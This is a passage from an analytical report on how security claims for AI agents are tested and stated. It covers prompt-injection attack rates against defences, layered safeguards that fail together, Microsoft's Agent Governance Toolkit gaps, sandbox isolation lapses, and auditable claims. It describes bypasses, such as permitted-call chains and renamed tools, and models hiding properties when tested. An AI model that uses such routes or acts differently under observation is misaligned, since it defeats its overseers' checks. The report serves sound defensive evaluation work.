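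The researchers also ran a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with its outside protections on, allowing only 25 attempts per scenario. A publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a version of the researchers' own attack succeeded in 6 of 80. The protections may have helped considerably, but this test cannot show how they would hold up against 320 attempts.

### Testing checks outside the model

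The study by Deep and colleagues, which is often relevant to claims about enforcement outside the model, compared nine configurations of the same chatbot over more than 20,000 attacks. Only the two with an output filter withstood the attacks. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. One configuration used it alone, and the other combined it with all the other defences. Each went through three runs of 5,000 attacks, and the scorer found no leaks in its 15,000 replies.

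When the researchers removed the filter from the combined configuration, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. The paper reports 5,000 attacks per run but a total of 15,000 for all six runs, and these figures are inconsistent.

The clean result is weak evidence because the filter and the scorer both search for exact text. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in code, both would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Even a million more attacks scored the same way would add little. The attacks also came from only six runs, and attempts within a run build on one another. If each run counts as one trial, six runs without a leak are compatible with an attacker succeeding in up to 39% of runs. The study tested whether secrets leak in a chat, not tool use. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing.

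The firm can avoid the scoring problem by checking an outside mailbox for unapproved messages instead of relying on the gateway's log. It should also vary its test messages, because a gateway that applies fixed rules will normally treat identical messages alike. Sending 400 different kinds of message can therefore reveal more than sending 15,000 copies of one.

Progent, an open-source defence, resembles the firm's gateway more closely. It checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, but a language model writes those rules and can loosen them during a task. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) designed an adaptive attack aimed at that model. They ran the whole test three times on three AgentDojo applications.

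| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most of the standard attacks. The adaptive result is harder to interpret, because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard ones even though it was designed to beat the defence. The researchers think their wording may have persuaded the agent less often, in which case 2.6% partly reflects a weak attack. They caution that they used only one attack template and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They describe the result as consistent with the idea that such defences are harder to beat, not as proof of it.

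The mean also includes an application in which no attack worked even without a defence. Excluding that application, the averages are about 6.4% for the standard attack and 4.0% for the adaptive one. The three runs gave almost identical means, but they repeated the same tasks and template, so their agreement is not evidence about other attacks. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

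### What a test report must state

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that are not meaningfully comparable. To judge whether a comparison is fair, readers need each report to give the details that can change the result.

| What to state | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
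| Version of the model, framework and defence | Of 500 newly generated attacks, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues |
| Configuration, including protections switched on or off | Argon's resistance to one attacker fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker could read its reasoning |
| Attacker's skill, knowledge and budget | Success against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew its design |
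| Number of attempts, scenarios and separate runs | 15,000 attempts may amount to only a few independent trials |
| Definition of success and method of scoring | An exact-text scorer misses a secret in code |
| Who ran the test, and what they sell | A developer may choose attacks that its product already stops |

A report should describe the attacker's budget by giving both the number of attempts allowed per scenario and the computing power or working time available, because 150 attempts by a weak model are a very different test from 150 by a strong one. It should also state whether the attacker could see the defence's responses.

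A result can be useful even when the testers have an interest in the outcome. Google DeepMind published a weakness in its own company's model, which is more persuasive than a favorable score would have been. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the kind of design they tested, so they had a reason to hope that Progent would resist the attack. But they report the model, settings, tasks, number of runs and measure of success, and they describe the attack's weaknesses, so another team would know how to repeat the test and which parts to make harder.

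### Claims that a property is absent

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Showing that a model has no hidden objective is much harder, because the model might behave differently during a test. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a model which hides a property whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model without the property, so nobody can tell the two apart from the record, however long it is.

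Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. The odds that the model has the hidden property, after a clean record, equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(clean record | property present) / P(clean record | property absent)

If a model hides the property perfectly, it is as likely to pass the tests as a model without the property, so passing doesn't change the odds that it has the property. If a model with the property fails one test in a thousand, and a model without it always passes, 3,000 independent clean tests reduce the odds to about a twentieth of what they were. The argument therefore depends on how well a model can distinguish a test from real use. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models did this, but that doesn't mean they can do it every time. Their argument is decisive if the model hides the property perfectly and weaker if it sometimes fails to, and a clean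 record alone cannot show which is the case.

One objection is that aviation and medicine also rely on tests that give only probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields know more about how their products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions the products will meet. They would supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model, such as from probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But outside testers rarely have access to a model's internal activity, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive.

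They also concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with moderate consequences, such as claims about limits on a specific capability, demographic bias or robustness to specified conditions. Tests can also show that a model has a capability, since one demonstration is enough.

A test can support the narrow claim "This gateway delivered none of 15,000 unapproved messages of these kinds", but not "Our agent has no hidden tendency to leak documents", which is a claim of absence. The firm may not need the broader claim to protect its email. If the gateway works and every other route out is closed, an unapproved email stays inside the firm whatever the model's objectives are, and testers can attack the gateway directly without having to learn them.

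## Do several layers of defence justify a stronger claim?

Defence in depth means using several protections so that the failure of one does not necessarily cause a breach. The firm's agent could have six: a model trained to resist injected instructions, classifiers that screen what the model reads and writes, a policy check at the mail gateway, isolation that closes other routes out, a person who approves external emails, and a log. Developers with a stack like this often want to make a much stronger security claim than any one layer could support. Whether that claim is justified depends on how often the layers fail together.

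A layer counts only against harm it can prevent. The log records a leak but doesn't stop it unless somebody reads the log in time to act. The mail gateway can't stop an agent from leaking a key through a DNS lookup, so the stack has one fewer layer of defence against that attack.

### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past two layers, A and B. Then

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses given that A missed).

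Suppose two layers, A and B, each miss 1% of attacks. If B's misses are independent of A's, 0.01% of attacks get past both, or one in 10,000. But if B misses half of the attacks that A misses, 0.5% get past both, or one in 200, which is fifty times as many. Testing each layer on its own would give the same results in both cases.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently, requires less testing than measuring the whole stack. By the rule of three, about 300 trials without a failure would support a bound of 1% for each layer, while a bound of 0.01% for the whole stack takes about 30,000. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

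### When some inputs are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even if their developers have never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with a function θ(x), which is the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

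P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the rate that independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Independence is therefore the best case for programs from the same pool of developers.

Suppose that 2% of attacks are hard and get past each layer half the time, and that the other 98% never succeed. Each layer then misses 1% of all attacks. Two layers together miss 2% × 50% × 50% = 0.5%, even though they fail independently on any given hard attack. A third such layer would reduce the rate to 0.25%, whereas multiplying the three separate rates would give 0.0001%.

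An attacker who learns which attacks are hard to stop will send only those. A quarter of them get past two layers and an eighth get past three. The third layer is still worth having because it halves the attacker's success rate, but from the separate figures we would expect it to divide the rate by a hundred.

Layers can work better together if different inputs are hard for each of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs developed by different methods, and show that these can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. In the example, if the 2% of attacks that are hard for A were all different from the 2% that are hard for B, nothing would get past both. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, conclude that each layer should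 be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. A second classifier trained on the same attacks as the first is unlikely to meet that standard.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The hope was that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.

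Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

The pairs differed greatly in how often they failed together. Programs 8 and 20 came from different universities, yet program 20 failed on all 323 inputs that program 8 failed on. Program 20 failed on fewer than 0.1% of inputs overall. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 that independence predicts. An average figure for "diverse" software would have been a poor guide to either pair.

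Some of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear, so a better one would not have prevented the mistake.

Critics objected that students are not professional developers, but Knight and Leveson note that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, raises a stronger objection. The task combined many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition shows up only when all the others are false. This hides and exposes the faults of different programs at the same moments, which could raise the rate of joint failure ten or a hundred times. The task may therefore have been close to a worst case. Later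 experiments with more careful development produced fewer shared faults. But in one of them, run by NASA, a majority vote among three programs failed on average a quarter as often as a single program, a much smaller improvement than multiplying the programs' failure rates would suggest.

### What an agent's layers share

In a common-cause failure, a single fault or event defeats several layers. The cause can be a hard input or a component that the layers share.

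| Two layers | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Agent's model, and a classifier built on a similar model | Hidden text that both treat as an ordinary instruction |
| Two checks in the agent's process | One compromised plugin |
| Approval page and mail gateway that read the same policy file | An attacker's address listed as internal |
| Agent's model, and a person who reads only the model's summary of an email | A misleading summary |
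| Agent's model, and a gateway that requires a signed permission | Hidden text, but only together with a stolen key, a mistaken approval or a flaw in the gateway |

The last pair is the most promising because its layers fail for different reasons. Persuasive text can change what a model writes, but it cannot make an invalid signature valid.

The misleading summary resembles a problem in some self-driving cars. Bloomfield and Rushby describe designs in which the safety check uses the same model of the road as the driving system. If a pedestrian is missing from that model, the check cannot protect them. For the same reason, the firm's approval page should show the real message, with its recipients and attachments.

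Approvers also get tired, and someone who can read every request when there are five a day may start to approve out of habit when there are 200, as Willison fears. The miss rate on a busy afternoon may then be far higher than the one measured on alert volunteers in a short test. The other layers can make this worse. If the model and the classifiers stop almost every attack, almost every request that reaches the approver is harmless, and careful reading starts to seem pointless. An attacker who can make the agent send a run of harmless requests first could exploit this.

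The firm can measure the problem by occasionally inserting requests that a careful reader would refuse and recording how often people approve them at different workloads. Until it does, it has no miss rate for this layer to use in any calculation.

### Measurements of AI safeguards together

In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, the second factor in the formula is the share of attacks that the probes missed among those the model had already missed. We can estimate it by dividing the attack success rate with the probes on tool results by the rate without them.

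| Model and setting | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, model and probes | Share missed by the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking off | 17.44% | 4.11% | 24% |
| Opus 4.8, thinking on | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| Opus 5, thinking on | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32% |
| Opus 5, thinking off | 0.41% | 0.18% | 44% |

The probes cut successful attacks by more than half in every row, so they were worth having. But they missed a larger share as the model became more resistant, possibly because attacks that beat a strong model also tend to be hard for the probes to catch. The figures can't establish that, because the attacker may have behaved differently with the probes on, and the last row is based on only about 33 successes in 8,000 attempts.

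They do show how misleading it could be to multiply separately measured rates. If the developer had tested the probes separately on easier attacks and found a miss rate of 5%, multiplying this by 0.56% would have predicted a joint rate of 0.03% for Opus 5 with thinking on, about a sixth of the measured rate.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports that open-source injection detectors mostly rely on fixed text patterns or fine-tuned classifiers, so two products with different names may well miss the same attacks. Munirathinam's own tool, prompt-shield, adds other kinds of detector, including one that looks for sudden changes in writing style. That detector ignores short texts by design, and all 20 attacks that exploited this got past it. The full set of detectors caught all 20, or 14 with the classifier switched off.

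This is some evidence that the layers fail for different reasons, although 20 catches out of 20 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. The tool's developer ran the test, and the attacks targeted one detector, whereas a serious attacker would target the whole stack.

Munirathinam also tried the tool on 50 new documents, 30 of which contained hidden instructions. The style detector had achieved a perfect score on an earlier artificial benchmark, so multiplying its miss rate by those of other detectors would have given a joint miss rate of zero. On the new documents, the style detector caught none of the 30, and it and two other detectors together caught 22, a joint miss rate of 27%.

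### A simple guard beneath the other layers

Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication argument simplistic, because it isn't feasible to show with more than modest confidence that the layers fail independently. They still recommend several layers, each with a different job, as in a nuclear power station. A control system runs the station, a second system steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops it if it exceeds those limits. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The other two make shutdowns rare, which matters because a shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

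For systems that use AI, they propose a conventionally engineered guard, without machine learning, that checks the AI components' behaviour while the system runs. The firm's gateway can serve as this guard, and the trained model and the classifiers can serve as the first two systems.

A guard of this kind also permits one sort of multiplication. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a probability, so that being 95% confident in the assurance of a system means allowing a 5% chance that it contains faults. If the gateway has no fault, no unapproved email gets through. If it has one, assume the worst, which is that every attack that gets past the model also gets past the gateway. Then, for each attack,

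P(unapproved email leaves) ≤ P(attack gets past the model) × P(gateway has a fault).

With 1% for the first factor and 5% for the second, the bound is 0.05%. Multiplying them is valid here because the second factor concerns the gateway's design, which is the same whatever the attacker sends, and because the bound already covers the worst case for how the failures coincide. The 1% still has to hold for the attacks the firm actually faces.

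A fault in the gateway is either present on every attempt or on none, so the chance that any attack ever succeeds stays at 5% or less, however many times the attacker tries. If a second classifier instead gave each attack an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. The 5% for the gateway is a judgement, though, and the firm has to be able to justify it from proofs, evaluations and tests of that gateway.

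This works only for properties that simple code can check, which leaves out harm such as a misstated settlement offer in a summary.

### Claims for a whole stack

According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), civil aviation guidelines let a company claim software diversity in place of some standard assurance practices, but the company has to demonstrate the specific benefit it claims. Airbus used diverse software in several families of aircraft, but their certification did not rely on it.

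The same rule would suit agent developers. The main claim about a stack should be the property that its strongest layer enforces, provided no action can bypass that layer. For the firm, that property is the gateway's rule about external email, stated with its assumptions. The developer can add a measured joint rate, the share of attacks that got past all the layers in a stated test where every layer was switched on and the attacker could target any of them. For harm that the gateway cannot detect, such as the misstated offer, the joint rate is the only figure available.

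A developer who has tested the layers only separately can still put an upper limit on their combined miss rate. If one layer missed 1% of a set of attacks and another missed 3% of the same set, the two together would have missed at most 1% of it. Multiplying the rates to get 0.03% would require evidence that the layers fail independently.

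## How far do published claims run ahead of the evidence?

Buyers can't evaluate a developer's evidence unless the developer publishes it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues searched public information on 30 widely used agents and found nothing to fill more than half of the entries about safety.

### What the developers of 30 agents publish

To be included in the index, an agent had to be publicly available by the end of 2025, be able to do general tasks with little supervision, and have either wide public interest or a large or prominent developer. The index lists 12 chat applications (including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), 5 browser agents, and 13 enterprise platforms where companies set up agents for their own business. It leaves out development frameworks that only software engineers can use, so it covers finished products rather than the packages behind them.

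Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from websites, documentation, papers and demos, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They did not attack the agents or run benchmarks. The companies had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and 4 of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

Eight of the fields cover safety topics such as sandboxing, third-party testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields.

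| Type of agent | Safety entries without information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Enterprise platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |

The paper found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere the paper counts only two, so four may be an overcount.

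Compliance standards were much easier to find. All but five agents had at least one on record, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. A buyer comparing these products will therefore often find a certificate but no results from testing the agent against attacks.

A developer with a blank entry may still have done the work. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they found nothing and reserve "none" for confirmed absence. A company may show its test reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or withhold details that would help an attacker. The counts also exclude anything published after the cutoff, such as Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which came out seven months later and includes tests of coding and browser agents.

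Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but it is also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, so a full record does not mean an agent is safer. Manus, another of those eight agents, had information in only one field, apparently the one for incidents, so outsiders seem to have supplied everything the public knows about its safety.

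### Evidence about the model, offered for the agent

Few of the published evaluations test the whole agent. Most of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The model's developer may have tested how often the model follows injected instructions, but the agent's developer then adds tools, memory, permissions and default settings, any of which can allow attacks that the model's tests didn't cover. On nine of the platforms, customers can choose among models from several providers, so a given model's test results may not apply to the model in use.

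Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of its browser agent, Comet, no third-party tests and no documented sandbox. In 2025, security researchers reported several ways to inject instructions into Comet, including through web pages. Perplexity's research may well have been sound, but users couldn't tell from it how Comet would behave.

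Results for the model are still worth reading, but they support a claim about only one component.

### Microsoft's claims for its Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free software that checks an agent's tool calls against a written policy before they run. It is a useful case because Microsoft has published its claims, a threat model and a list of limitations, which anyone can compare.

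In April 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* described the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for AI agents, with "deterministic, sub-millisecond policy enforcement". According to maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, the project's front page reports a policy violation rate in red-team tests of 26.67% when only a prompt restrained the agent and 0.00% when the toolkit enforced the rules.

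Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a post about the protocol many agents use to reach their tools, describes the method behind the first number. Microsoft's own team used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid. Microsoft explains 26.67% as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of 45, although 16 of 60 gives the same percentage. Microsoft concludes that nobody should treat a model's obedience to instructions as a security boundary. The test supports this conclusion well, since a dozen successful attacks are more than enough to prove a weakness.

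The 0.00% is much weaker evidence. No violations in 45 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, and a person trying to beat the toolkit would write new prompts instead of using these. If a violation means a tool call that the policy forbids, an engine that checks every call against that policy should score zero unless it has a bug. The result would show that the engine works, which is worth knowing, but it would leave out all the harm that an agent can do with permitted calls. A toolkit that blocked everything would also score 0.00%, so the figure means little without the result for the 15 valid prompts.

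The first gap that Microsoft describes in its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is that an agent can cause harm using only permitted calls. If the policy lets an agent read a database and post to a chat channel, the agent can read the customer list and post it publicly, because the toolkit checks each call separately and would approve both. Microsoft also states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning.

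The table compares Microsoft's broader statements with its own fuller account.

| Claim | Fuller account | How far the account supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The toolkit checks every action before it runs | It does so once a developer has set it up correctly and loaded a policy; if the check crashes, it refuses the action | Supported, on that condition |
| Enforcement takes less than a millisecond | True of the policy check; a message between agents on a distributed network takes 5 to 50 milliseconds | Supported for a single agent in one process |
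| The toolkit is like a kernel for agents | It is application-layer middleware and does not isolate programs through the operating system or hardware | An analogy only |
| Logs record the outcome of each call | Logs record the attempt and the decision, without verifying whether the action succeeded | Contradicted |
| Security is the default | With no policy loaded, the toolkit allows every action | Contradicted |
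| The toolkit addresses all ten OWASP risks | It has a feature aimed at each risk, with the gaps described above | Depends on what "addresses" means |

The last row matters most because the ten risks were the headline. Microsoft lists a "semantic intent classifier" against goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent to a different task, and a majority vote among several models against poisoned memory. Both may help, but a vote among models is not a fixed rule, so "deterministic" describes the rule engine and not all ten protections. Models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

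Saying that a product "addresses" a risk can mean that it has a feature intended for that risk, or that the feature works against an attacker. A mapping from risks to features supports only the first meaning. The same is true of Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which grades the toolkit against NIST's guidance using the project's source code, documentation, benchmarks and policy templates. This is a reasonable way to show that a control exists, but showing that it works requires someone to attack it.

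Microsoft counts seven of OWASP's ten MCP risks as fully covered by the toolkit, including "Context Injection & Over-Sharing". But Microsoft also describes over-sharing that the toolkit would miss, in which an agent retrieves a confidential personnel document with a permitted search and summarises it in a permitted chat message. A firm worried about confidential documents might read the "Yes" in the coverage table and not learn about this exception.

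Microsoft's *Governing MCP Tool Calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* is more carefully worded. It lists controls for the same ten risks but says only that they "can help address" them, and it adds that the toolkit does not by itself guarantee compliance with any law. In the post's worked example, the scanner flags a tool whose name misspells "read_file" and whose description contains the phrase "ignore previous". This shows that the scanner recognises those two signs, and the post claims only that such a scan can flag indicators of an attack.

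### When "governed" means nothing is enforced

If a developer at the firm adds the toolkit to the document agent but forgets to load the policy file, every action goes through. Microsoft says the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". The partners might then tell a client, in good faith, that the agent is governed.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists this among four configurations that leave an agent without effective control. Another is a tool registered under an unexpected name. If the firm's rule applies to `send_email` and a plugin offers the same function as `dispatch_message`, the rule does not stop the call. Strict mode, which refuses anything the policy does not explicitly allow, closes both gaps. The sample policy in the .NET post also refuses by default, so a developer who copied it would be safer than one who started with nothing.

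Microsoft listed "Make security the default, not an add-on" among the lessons of the project. The launch post also mentions more than 9,500 tests, but tests check only for problems that someone anticipated. It took an outside firm, Periculo, to identify the four configurations, and Microsoft credits it by name.

Microsoft deserves credit for disclosing these gaps. Almost every criticism above comes from its own documents, which give a concrete example of each gap and suggest what else to install. *Securing MCP* repeats the warning about sequences of permitted calls and links to the full list. A competing framework with no such page may have all the same gaps, so ranking products by how few limitations they admit would favor vendors that disclose less.

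The short claim reaches more people than the list. Someone who reads only the launch announcement will see the claim that the toolkit addresses all ten risks and a general warning that "no security layer is a silver bullet", but not the specific gaps a buyer would need to plan around.

Test results can also go out of date. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, describes the toolkit as a preview whose version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into 5, so results from April may no longer apply to the code a customer installs. Rubinlake found no documented production deployments. It also cites an independent analysis that found 15 ways to bypass the toolkit but judged its architecture sound on paper. Rubinlake recommends trying the toolkit on one non-critical agent and assuming that the 15 findings apply until someone has checked the version in use.

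### Advisories for other agent software

A vulnerability advisory is a developer's notice that certain versions of its software have a flaw. It tends to be more precise than a security page because users need to know whether they are affected. In its advisory on CVE-2025-55284, the `ping` flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic attributes the problem to an overly broad list of safe commands and says it affects versions before 1.0.4. Users can compare that number with their installed version, whereas the claim "Claude Code asks before it runs risky commands" gives them no similar detail to check.

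Microsoft cites two advisories about MCP software. One covers a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, that let an attacker run commands without logging in. The other covers the official Python package for MCP, which did not turn on its DNS rebinding protection by default. In a DNS rebinding attack, a malicious web page gets the visitor's browser to talk to a program on the visitor's own computer. Microsoft points out that only a patch fixes such bugs. The attack may never pass through a policy engine in front of the tools, because the attacker connects directly to the flawed program.

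A lack of advisories can also mislead users, because each project decides what counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, publishes a trust model that excludes prompt injection unless the attack also crosses a security boundary. It also excludes changes to files in the agent's workspace that the operator controls. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this trust model mature, and the exclusions are defensible for software that one person runs on their own machine with their own passwords. But a lack of open advisories does not show that OpenClaw resists prompt injection.

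### A scan of six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues also ran Agent Audit, a program that searches an agent's source code and configuration for risky patterns, on six well-known projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The program reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the language model sends without checking it, which the researchers describe as the default way developers write such tools.

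The total is easy to misuse because only 134 findings were in the highest tier of confidence. A finding of this kind marks code that looks dangerous, without requiring proof that an attacker could reach it. A tool that runs any command the model sends is alarming on a laptop full of client files but may be acceptable in a sealed test environment.

In a second scan, a later version of the same program produced 680 raw findings on OpenClaw. Its automatic triage classed 615, or 90.4%, as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its plugins wide powers. Of the remaining 65, the researchers list 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. The likely false-positive rate does not carry over to the six projects, whose code is different, but it is a good reason not to read 617 as a count of vulnerabilities.

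Nian and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses of their study. They built the scanner themselves, looked only at open-source code, and would like independent replication. They wanted to know whether outsiders could later reconstruct what an agent did, and they use security findings as indirect evidence. They call the result a lower bound, arguing that projects that miss basic security are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit. The argument is plausible, but it depends on most of the findings being real.

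The scan also provides little evidence about whether developers exaggerate. Generative Agents simulates human behaviour and MLAgentBench is a benchmark, so their developers had no particular reason to promise security. A finding contradicts a claim only where a developer has made one. The scan does suggest that a company building a product on research code should not assume that somebody has already secured it.

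The same paper reports a result similar to Microsoft's 0.00%. Aegis, a program from the same research group that inspects tool calls before they run, blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set. That is again compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. But the researchers also report that Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, so it does not simply block everything. They state that the results do not show that one such layer solves agent safety. In a short disclosure card, they also acknowledge that Aegis only partly records who delegated a task to whom and cannot recover missing logs.

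### Isolation that nobody had confirmed

"Sandboxed" is among the most common security claims about agents. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing or a virtual machine for 9 of the 30 agents in the index. Documentation describes the intended set-up, and two cases from 2026 show how the running system can differ from it, even at companies with far more security expertise than a typical buyer.

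In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the agents had no direct internet access, but a shared service inside the test environment made outside requests for them. The safety of outside systems depended on the stronger claim that the agents could not reach the internet at all, which was false.

In Anthropic's more ordinary case, some evaluations were misconfigured and lacked the isolation the company had assumed. A design document could have described the intended setup accurately and still been wrong about the system that was running.

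As a simple test before each run, testers could try to contact their own outside server from inside the environment. This should catch a missing barrier like the one in Anthropic's evaluations. OpenAI's setup could easily have passed this test because the direct route was closed, so the testers there would also have needed a list of every service the agents could use and what each one could reach.

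These incidents happened during evaluations, when developers are testing what an agent will do and may have switched off some protections, so they don't show how often commercial sandboxes fail. But they give buyers a reason to ask when someone last tested the isolation from inside the sandbox, in its current configuration.

### Five causes

The failures in this section have different causes, and each calls for a different check.

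| Cause | Example | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | A model's test results stand in for results about an agent with tools and memory | Ask exactly which product the testers attacked |
| Wrong version | A customer relies on April's results for a toolkit that has since been reorganised | Compare the version in the report with the one installed |
| Unsafe default | The Agent Governance Toolkit allows everything if no policy is loaded | Attempt a forbidden action on a fresh installation |
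| Unmediated path | A shared service carries requests out of OpenAI's test environment | List every component that can reach the outside |
| Untested assumption | Anthropic's evaluations lack the isolation the company assumed | Test the barrier from inside before each run |

Some cases could go in more than one row, so it helps to work out which cause applies. The `ping` flaw looks like an unmediated path, but the command did go through Claude Code's permission check. The cause was an untested assumption that `ping` was harmless. Similarly, a call to the renamed email tool goes through the toolkit's check but matches no rule, so the default allows it. The firm can fix this with one setting. In the case of OpenAI's shared service, however, no policy engine setting could have stopped the requests, because they never passed through the engine.

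## How should a claim be worded so that others can check it?

If a dashboard labels an agent "governed" when nobody has loaded a policy, the label is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't refer to any particular policy. Zhao proposes settling what a claim means before anyone looks at the evidence. The idea comes from accountants, who ask before agreeing to check a company's statement whether there are suitable criteria to check it against and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained.

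In Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it fixes four things in advance:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which sets out what findings lead to what verdict

A firm should define the terms of its claim before it checks its logs. If it has already found an embarrassing email there, it might be tempted to decide that the recipient was not "external".

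### The firm's statement, rewritten

"A person approves every external email" specifies none of the four. Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each of these emails to fall within a grant, a permission from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of all grants, and the mail gateway's log of all deliveries.

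The new claim is much narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments, although an agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body. It allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient, so each email doesn't need its own approval. It also covers only one month and one version of the policy. A client who read the original sentence would probably have expected more on all these points. The firm can widen the claim, but it then needs records to support it, such as a fingerprint of each message's text.

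Zhao allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that any email in scope violated the policy. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope, and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Five states of the evidence

Zhao constructed these records for teaching. The gateway here only records deliveries, unlike the stricter gateway in earlier sections.

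| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration | March claim undecidable |
| B | Matching entries for one email in all three logs | This email met the policy |
| C | A confirmation in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | March claim contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant in the agent's log, and a gap in the server's log | This email undecidable |
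| E | Three emails in the agent's signed log, but four in the gateway's | Fourth email undecidable |

In state A, the configuration includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but not what it did in March.

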